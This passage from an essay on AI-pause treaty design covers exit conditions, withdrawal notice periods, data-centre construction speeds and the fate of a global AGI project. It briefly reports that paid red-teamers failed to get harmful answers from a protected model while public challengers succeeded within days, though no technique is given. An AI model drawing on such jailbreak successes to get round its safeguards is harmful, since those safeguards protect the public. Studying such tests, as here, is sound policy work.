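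Practical tests are easier to arrange but also easier to misread. In one that Finke describes, paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected AI model, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relaxed its limit after the private test would have done so too early.

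A lack of incidents is simpler to check, but an uneventful record with weak models is little evidence of how stronger ones will behave. Someone who wanted the pause to continue could also deliberately cause an incident. A fixed time limit is the easiest to verify and has good precedents, but it is unrelated to safety, and companies could spend the final year preparing to race.

Under the law of treaties, a state could generally leave a treaty with no exit condition only if all the other members agreed or circumstances changed fundamentally. Finke suggests that an outsider close to overtaking the members might count as such a change. Finke rates the precedent for having no exit condition as low in the text but medium in the table.

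If the pause ends on the condition that a global AI project exists, that condition is easy to verify because everyone can see whether it has been met. It rates only medium on accuracy because the project reduces risk indirectly, by letting the builders spend more on safety. It rates low on sovereignty because the project could become powerful compared with any single member, and low on precedent because governments have never coordinated on that scale. If the condition required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the pause in force by refusing.

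If MAGIC opens on the first day of the pause, members meet the condition immediately, so they cannot use it to decide when to raise the limit for anyone else. An exclusive project therefore needs an exit condition based on what it has achieved.

### Five years, then perhaps two more

Finke recommends an initial five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the restrictions, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The members would have to accept these conditions before the next phase could begin. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

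This follows the example of the ozone treaties. Governments agreed to study the problem in 1985 and to binding limits two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI moves much faster, Finke would set limits first and exit conditions later.

The weakness is that governments must agree to extend the pause, so one that wanted to race could reject every proposal and wait for the pause to expire. MIRI's draft avoids this by having no expiry date.

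### What a state could do in four months

A state could leave Finke's agreement after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. Finke keeps the notice period short so that if a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips and started building a data centre, members could leave before it was finished.

Finke cites a plan to build a one-gigawatt data centre in 12 months and a record of about four months for a frontier site. The record matches xAI's claim in *Our gigafactory of compute* that it built the Colossus data centre in 122 days. Most large sites take longer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt, partly based on projections. Epoch AI covers only some American sites, and its dates are approximate.

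Suppose a member gave notice, already had the chips and built as fast as xAI. Four months later it could have a site with 100,000 H100s, and 12 days after that it could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Other governments would have about 19 weeks to change its mind, start building their own sites or stop it by force.

The countries that matter most could start large training runs without building new data centers. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that a Microsoft site in Atlanta could repeat GPT-4's training 23 times a month. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as Epoch AI estimates, four months at that site would allow 18 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. By November 2026 the largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) drew about a gigawatt for its computers alone. If the United States decided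 to leave, it could use the notice period to collect data, hire researchers and test code on small models, then start training the day it was free to.

A short notice period for withdrawal helps members respond to an outsider but gives them little protection from each other. In MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues set the period at 12 months and require a departing state to hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. Other members could still use force against that state if it began dangerous work. Scher and colleagues accept that such rules may fail, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They suggest that the United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters, or that countries could keep important hardware on the territory of third parties.

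A member that gives notice should immediately lose its access to the project's laboratories and its share of any key, and the other members should assume that it knows the project's methods.

### MIRI's conditions for lifting the ban

Scher and colleagues list four conditions that governments might require before lifting their restrictions. Alignment researchers would need a years-long record of success, and experts would have to agree that their methods work on superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology. The fourth condition is a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution. World leaders might also require progress on unemployment, power concentration or the risk of conflict.

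The project in MIRI's list comes after most of the safety research, whereas MAGIC would do that research itself. If that research requires more advanced models, MIRI's first two conditions may never be met.

Members would review the agreement every three years, but changing it would require consensus in the council. Either China or the United States could therefore keep the pause in place even after every expert considered it unnecessary.

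The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement also requires strong public support, which MIRI's list does not. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports that the institute's polling found 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. The poll shows support for a ban, but not how the public would approve ending it. Votes in national parliaments would test public support more clearly than a poll, though they would leave out people in countries without free elections.

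### If the project shows that safe systems can be built

The project would hold the models, and members would use them on guarded chips. Governments should not lift the ban on other developers immediately. Proof that one design is safe does not show that other designs are safe, and a company that rejected the project's methods could still build something dangerous. Governments would have to replace the single compute limit with licences for developers who used the proven design and accepted inspection.

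They should also avoid relaxing two restrictions at once. If the limit on training compute rose tenfold just as the project published a method that cut the compute needed for training a hundredfold, everyone else's effective compute could rise a thousandfold. Publishing the method first and observing the results for a year before raising the limit would be slower but much easier to reverse.

Success also gives the project's managers their best excuse for staying in control. They could always argue that newcomers had less experience, which would be true because the law had kept newcomers from gaining any. Hausenloy and colleagues do not set a date or condition for ending MAGIC's monopoly. The treaty body should decide on licences without giving the project a vote.

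Intelsat is a partial precedent for giving up a monopoly. It kept a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for over a decade, then faced competition from domestic systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Its members privatised it in 2001. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) attributes the privatisation largely to competition and the end of the Cold War. An AGI project under a global pause would face no competitors until governments allowed them.

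The charter should make the project's exemption from the ban expire on a fixed date, while the ban stays in place. The project would then have to stop building too, unless most of the members that don't host it voted to renew the exemption. Its owners would lose the most from delay, so they would have a reason to negotiate rules for everyone.

### If it finds that they cannot be built

In this case, the ban would stay, and the project should close or return to studying models below the limit. No remaining use of its most advanced models would justify the danger. Members should watch the weights and storage devices being destroyed, although a hidden copy might survive.

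Getting anyone to announce failure would be harder. Even after proving that one method does not work, researchers can hardly prove that none ever will, so the staff could always ask for another five years. But the exemption would have an expiry date, and to renew it, the project would have to show members what it had learned since the last vote.

A failed project could still leave a permanent monopoly if its owners kept the models for research, or in case someone broke the pause. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a worrying precedent. Most of its members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament in good faith. All five still have nuclear weapons, and the other countries lost the leverage of a future vote on renewal when members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995.

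### If the members disagree

American experts might judge a model safe when Chinese experts do not. If the two governments each hold part of the key, the model stays locked, the project keeps custody of it, and the ban on everyone else continues. If the host country can run the model alone, its view prevails, and the other members have given up their own development for a project they no longer control.

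*AGI Governance through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* proposes giving every participating country significant power to halt dangerous development anywhere. This lets a minority that correctly sees a danger act on it, but it also makes mistaken vetoes likely. If 20 members each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe model, there would be a 64% chance of at least one objection. If it took three objections to stop the model, the chance of wrongly stopping it would be about 7.5%.

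A long deadlock could make the monopoly permanent without anyone choosing it. The project would keep its staff, budget and existing models, and its host might prefer the deadlock to any settlement that let others build. If members cannot resolve a dispute within, say, a year, they should suspend the use of all models above the limit, though this would work only if the controllers obeyed the suspension.

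Members that lost patience could withdraw, and the first departure might prompt others. It would be better for the members to agree to divide the project. Each government would take back its staff and money, the models would stay sealed with several countries holding the keys, and the ban would again apply to all of them.
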